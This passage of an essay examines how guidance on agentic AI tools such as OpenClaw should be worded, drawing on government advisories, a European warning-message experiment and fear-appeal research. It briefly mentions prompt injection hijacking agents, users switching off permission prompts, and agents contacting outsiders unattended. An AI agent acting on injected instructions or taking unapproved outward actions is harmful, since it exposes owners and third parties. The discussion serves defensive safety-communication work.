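In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the Five Eyes agencies address agents in general and tell organisations to use them only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering less risky solutions, including dropping low-value work altogether. But the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the co-authors, left out the limit to low-risk tasks when it announced the guidance by email. The email (CISA, 2026) mentions restricted access, monitoring and threat modelling, so anyone who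 read only that would have learned the precautions but not which tasks to keep away from agents.

Singapore's advice is more welcoming. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), the case study described earlier, aims to support "safe and responsible experimentation", though it tells individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) mentions "real productivity benefits" before any risk. An undecided reader would probably conclude that careful people do install OpenClaw.

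Of the six, Willison's October 2025 talk makes running Claude Code without permission prompts sound the most appealing, although he argued both for and against it. He said that without the prompts it "feels like a completely different product", and described three projects he had finished that way in 48 hours, one of them while he had breakfast. Then he explained prompt injection and called a sandbox the only credible solution. A listener who had always kept the prompts on would have learned a good deal about the danger, but also about the benefits of turning them off.

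### Instructions and threats

The European experiment is the best evidence on wording. *Nudging Online Security Behaviour with Warning Messages* (Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego, 2016), a report for the European Commission, describes it. In late 2015, 5,065 people in Germany, Sweden, Poland, Spain and the UK bought a desktop wallpaper from a mock online shop. They could connect instantly, or wait a minute and type a long code for a secure connection. They could download the wallpaper free from an untrusted seller or pay a trusted one €2. They chose a password, and at the end they could log out or move on. Part of their pay depended on how safely they behaved.

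Each participant was randomly assigned one of ten messages, which stayed on the screen. The simplest was just "Navigate safely." A second added that it was easy to reduce the risk of an attack by choosing secure connections, logging out and using strong passwords. A third instead warned of a virus or stolen data, and a fourth included both the steps and the warning.

| Message | Chose secure connection | Chose trusted seller | Password strength (0 to 6) | Logged out |
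|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Navigate safely" only | 83% | 52% | 3.03 | 18% |
| With steps | 87% | 63% | 3.44 | 36% |
| With threat | 87% | 67% | 3.08 | 18% |
| With steps and threat | 86% | 68% | 3.51 | 32% |

Naming the steps doubled the share of people who logged out, while describing only the threat did not change it. But describing the threat worked at least as well as naming the steps at getting people to pay for the trusted seller, which none of the messages mentioned. A likely explanation is that the two sellers were side by side on the screen, so a worried shopper could see what to do, whereas few people think to log out unless reminded. If so, a warning may be enough to influence a choice the reader is already facing, such as whether to install an agent, but someone who has already decided to install one needs instructions.

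The threat also drove people away. Of those who saw it, 66.2% quit before the end, compared with 62.1% of those who saw the plain message. Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego treat this difference as a possible source of bias, since the most cautious people may have left. For safer-use guidance, the quit rates are also a measure of take-up, though that was not their purpose.

Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego averaged the four behaviours into a safety score from 0 to 1, which was 0.51 with the plain message, 0.56 with the threat and 0.61 with both threat and steps. If each person's risk is 1 minus this score, we can roughly estimate total risk by multiplying it by the number of people who stayed in the study per 100 who saw the message. This gives 18.6 for the plain message, 14.9 for the threat and 14.1 for the combination. The threat reduced risk partly by losing participants, while the combined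 message did so mostly by getting the people who stayed to behave more safely. Quitting an online study is much easier than giving up a tool that might save hours a week, so the size of the effect on take-up won't carry over to agents.

It is less clear whether advice should emphasise gains or losses. In the same experiment, telling people they could win the full payment by behaving safely worked about as well as telling them they could lose part of it. It also didn't clearly matter whether the message described an unlikely attack that would cost them a lot or a likely one that would cost them little. But *Framing Effects on Online Security Behavior* (Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which a warning about losses made people behave more securely. Since the results are mixed, a writer may as well use whichever description is more accurate.

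### Does fear work?

Health researchers have argued for decades about whether frightening people changes their behaviour. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* summarises a review by Ruiter and colleagues of sixty years of research. Messages changed behaviour more when they convinced people that a precaution worked and that they could manage it than when they threatened people. One theory, described in *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, is that frightened people either deal with the danger or deal with their fear, for instance by rejecting the message. They are more likely to deal with the danger if the precaution is achievable.

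Researchers disagree mostly about how much it helps to include a threat. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites Kok and colleagues, who think fear works only in very rare cases, and others who find that it improves attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *Change of risk behaviour in young people* reports that Kok and colleagues argue a threat helps only people who feel very capable of acting on it, and that their critics accuse them of reading the evidence one-sidedly.

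Much of this research measures what people intend to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study the frightening message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Research on computer security has a similar gap. In *When information security depends on font size*, a prominent, alarming warning produced more fear and stronger intentions than a faint, mild one, but people who intend to set up a sandbox may never set one up.

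For people who haven't installed OpenClaw, a warning followed by "don't install it" describes a danger they can easily avoid. It is much less useful to a shopkeeper whose agent already answers customers' messages, and who may find it easier to dismiss the warning than to give up the agent. The best argument for including both the advice against installing and the safer-use guidance is that each gives a different reader something they can do.

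### Order, exclusions and the word "safe"

Most other choices of wording rest on judgement. It makes sense to put the recommendation against use first, because many readers stop there and anyone summarising the page is more likely to include it. But people who already run the agent may then decide the page isn't for them and leave before reaching the precautions. A link beside the warning that takes existing users to the precautions would help.

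A guide should also say who shouldn't proceed. One OpenClaw maintainer, quoted by the software company TextCortex, called the project "far too dangerous" for anyone who can't use a command line. That test is easy to apply, but it implies that everyone who passes is qualified, and knowing how to use a command line doesn't stop prompt injection. It would be better to exclude people based on what they could expose. A rule against connecting an agent to clients' email, for example, applies to experts too and protects the clients.

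Readers also need to know what the precautions don't protect, as the history of light cigarettes suggests. Stating those limits could discourage some readers, since according to research on fear, people are less likely to take a step they think is useless. Pairing each benefit with its limit should reduce that problem. For example, a spare computer protects the files on the reader's laptop, but not the inbox the agent logs into.

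The word "safe" tends to hide those limits. McKerchar puts "safely" in scare quotes, while Microsoft uses the phrase "minimum safe operating posture" without them. "Safer" is more accurate if the writer says what the agent is safer than, since a sandboxed agent is safer than the default setup but riskier than no agent. However, a page that avoids the word "safe" may be harder to find, because people search for how to run OpenClaw safely. A page could be titled "Is OpenClaw safe?" and begin with "No", which would reach those people without reassuring them.

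### When to stop

Few guides include criteria for when to stop using an agent. Microsoft tells users to rebuild the installation immediately if the agent behaves oddly, but rebuilding prepares them to keep using it. VentureBeat suggests using only throwaway identities for the first 30 days, which lets people see what the agent does with invented data before it can access anything real.

A month without an incident is very weak evidence that an agent is safe. An agent with a 4% chance of an incident in a year has a 99.7% chance of getting through 30 days without one, and an agent with a 40% yearly chance still has about a 96% chance. A reader who treats the trial as a test will almost always conclude that the agent passed, at either level of risk.

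A rule for when to stop using an agent works better if it depends on something the user can see, such as a message the agent sent without being asked, or the user's own habit of approving requests unread. Such rules miss silent data theft, so they can't replace limits on access. Following them also means giving up convenience just when the agent has become useful, and nobody knows how many people would do that.

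### Advice during installation, and safe defaults

A warning in the installer can hardly attract new users, because the people who see it have already decided to try the agent. They can also still act on it. The European messages appeared at the point of use, and most of the people who quit did so then, which suggests that even a late warning can deter some people. But nobody in that experiment got the advice in advance, so it can't show which timing is better.

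Managers and parents often need advice before anyone opens an installer, and outside advisers can't add messages to other people's software. A message at the point of use can also do harm if it includes a way to bypass the protection, like OpenClaw's error message, which included instructions for keeping an unencrypted connection.

Safe defaults avoid most of the problem of getting people to follow safety advice. UiPath's *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments* describes a virtual machine that the automation company's employees can start with one command and that sends its logs straight to the company. UiPath wanted this protected setup to take little more effort than an ordinary installation.

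Making the protected setup easy may also attract users, but a default can offset far more growth than a guide can. If a default cuts every user's risk by 80%, the number of users would have to grow fivefold to cancel the benefit. If a guide offers the same protection but only 30% of users follow it, 32% growth is enough. The margin is much smaller for outsiders. If the same default cuts the risk to them by only 20%, 25% growth in users cancels the benefit.

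Labs and cloud companies should build isolation and limited access into the default installation before they make installing easier. Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud all launched one-click OpenClaw installation, which made it easier for people without technical knowledge to deploy an insecure tool, according to Security Boulevard.

### What the adviser has to gain

Security companies profit most when customers use something dangerous and worry about it, so conditional advice suits them better than a ban or silence. Researchers at the network company Cisco called OpenClaw an "absolute nightmare", while Cisco (2026), in a company blog post, called it "a genuine step toward usable agentic AI" and recommended its own scanning tools, some of which are free. Both opinions may be sincere and correct, but neither is advice to avoid OpenClaw.

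Microsoft lists five basic guardrails, then gives a table that matches each security task to Microsoft products. The table helps its customers, but other readers may conclude that they can't protect themselves without buying something. A vendor could easily add a free way to do each task and say which of the recommended products it sells.

AI labs profit more directly than security advocates when people use agents. They also control the product, so if a lab knows that a setting is dangerous, it should usually change the setting before it writes a warning. Labs can see how people use their agents, so they have less excuse for claiming, without checking, that a precaution works. Tobacco companies marketed light cigarettes as safer when they weren't, which is a good reason to hold labs to a stricter standard than outsiders.

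Independent advisers are freer to advise against using an agent, but they are often enthusiasts whose circumstances differ from their readers'. Willison mentioned in his talk that most of his code is already public, so a leak would do him little harm. He told people with sensitive code to think harder about network restrictions. More advisers should disclose their circumstances, because it helps readers judge whether the advice suits their own.

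Governments also have an interest in adoption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that it was "encouraging responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The acting director of CISA said the agency was committed to supporting American adoption of AI, according to the website Shadow AI Watch. IMDA drew on the experience of several companies, including Microsoft and Tencent. Those companies know a lot about running agents, but Tencent also sells OpenClaw hosting and was unlikely to advise against using agents. Because readers may take official instructions as approval, an agency should state whether it recommends adoption or is only advising people who have already chosen it.

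### The case for saying only "don't"

Abstinence advice is better when nobody has good reason to think the precautions work. If they don't work, break-even growth is zero, and the instructions can only attract users or make them overconfident. Writers should include a step only if they can point to a test, an incident or a clear technical reason why it would help. If no steps remain, the advice should only be not to use the agent.

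The argument is also strong when outsiders bear the harm. Readers have little personal reason to keep up a precaution that protects strangers, and the strangers can't refuse the risk. One example is an agent that submits code to other people's projects unattended. After the incident with the Australian gym's waiting list, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that a person review and approve what agents do, particularly where they may deal with other users or outside services. Such review could work for a few messages a day, but labs and advocates should simply tell an owner who wants hundreds of unattended contacts not to do it.

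Opponents of bans reply that people will ignore them. Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* points out that employees who can't install OpenClaw at work may still run it on personal devices. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* says that an outright ban isn't the most effective approach, but it doesn't compare companies that banned OpenClaw with companies that didn't. Abstinence training had no detectable effect on pregnancies in the Kenyan trial, which gives this view some support. But companies, unlike schools, can back a ban with technical blocks.

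Advice not to use an agent may also work better if it offers a substitute. McKerchar warns that saying no without offering alternatives often leads to frustration and broken rules, and recommends giving staff a list of approved AI tools and a proper way to try new ones. Someone who mainly wants help with a calendar might accept a more restricted assistant. Recommending a substitute also avoids teaching people how to run the dangerous version, but the adviser should have checked the alternative and shouldn't profit from the switch.

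### Rewriting a paragraph

Here is an invented paragraph of the usual kind. Its precautions resemble the list for individuals from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore.

> OpenClaw can save you hours every week. To run it safely, install it on a device without sensitive data, avoid administrator accounts, choose trusted skills, require approval for high-stakes actions and keep the software updated.

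As conditional advice, it might read:

> Don't install OpenClaw. If it would handle your employer's data or other people's private messages, stop here. If you run it anyway, do three things first. Put it on a computer that you can wipe and that has none of your files or passwords on it. Give it only new accounts created for it. Don't let it send messages, submit forms or post anything unless separate software holds each one until you approve it. These steps protect the files and accounts you keep away from OpenClaw. They don't protect anything you give it, and you may not be able to tell if that has been stolen. Turn it off if it does something you didn't ask for, or if you notice you're approving requests without reading them. Don't connect a real account, even if the first few weeks go well.

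| Change | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first, and no promise of saved hours | Hurried readers see it, and the page stops selling the agent | Judgement |
| Named exclusion | Employers and correspondents didn't choose the risk | Judgement |
| Specific actions instead of "trusted" and "high-stakes" | Readers know exactly what to do | Evidence from the European experiment, though on shopping |
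| Spare computer and new accounts | A hijacked agent has less to steal or destroy | Evidence from incident reports and technical reasoning |
| Hold on everything outgoing | Outsiders get some protection | Technical reasoning; whether owners will keep it on is unknown |
| Limits of the steps, and no "safely" | Readers are less likely to overrate their protection | Judgement, with indirect support from light cigarettes |
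| Stopping rule and no real accounts | A quiet month doesn't become a reason to widen access | Judgement |

The new version is about four times as long, which will lose some readers. It also leaves out advice on updates and on vetting skills. These matter less to the owner when the computer holds nothing valuable, but a malicious skill could still use the agent against other people, so a fuller guide should include them. Many readers won't manage to set up the hold on outgoing messages. For them, the advice is in effect not to let the agent contact anyone, which is intentional.

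An adviser with room for only two sentences could write: "Don't install OpenClaw. If you install it anyway, use a spare computer and new accounts, and don't let it contact anyone without your approval."
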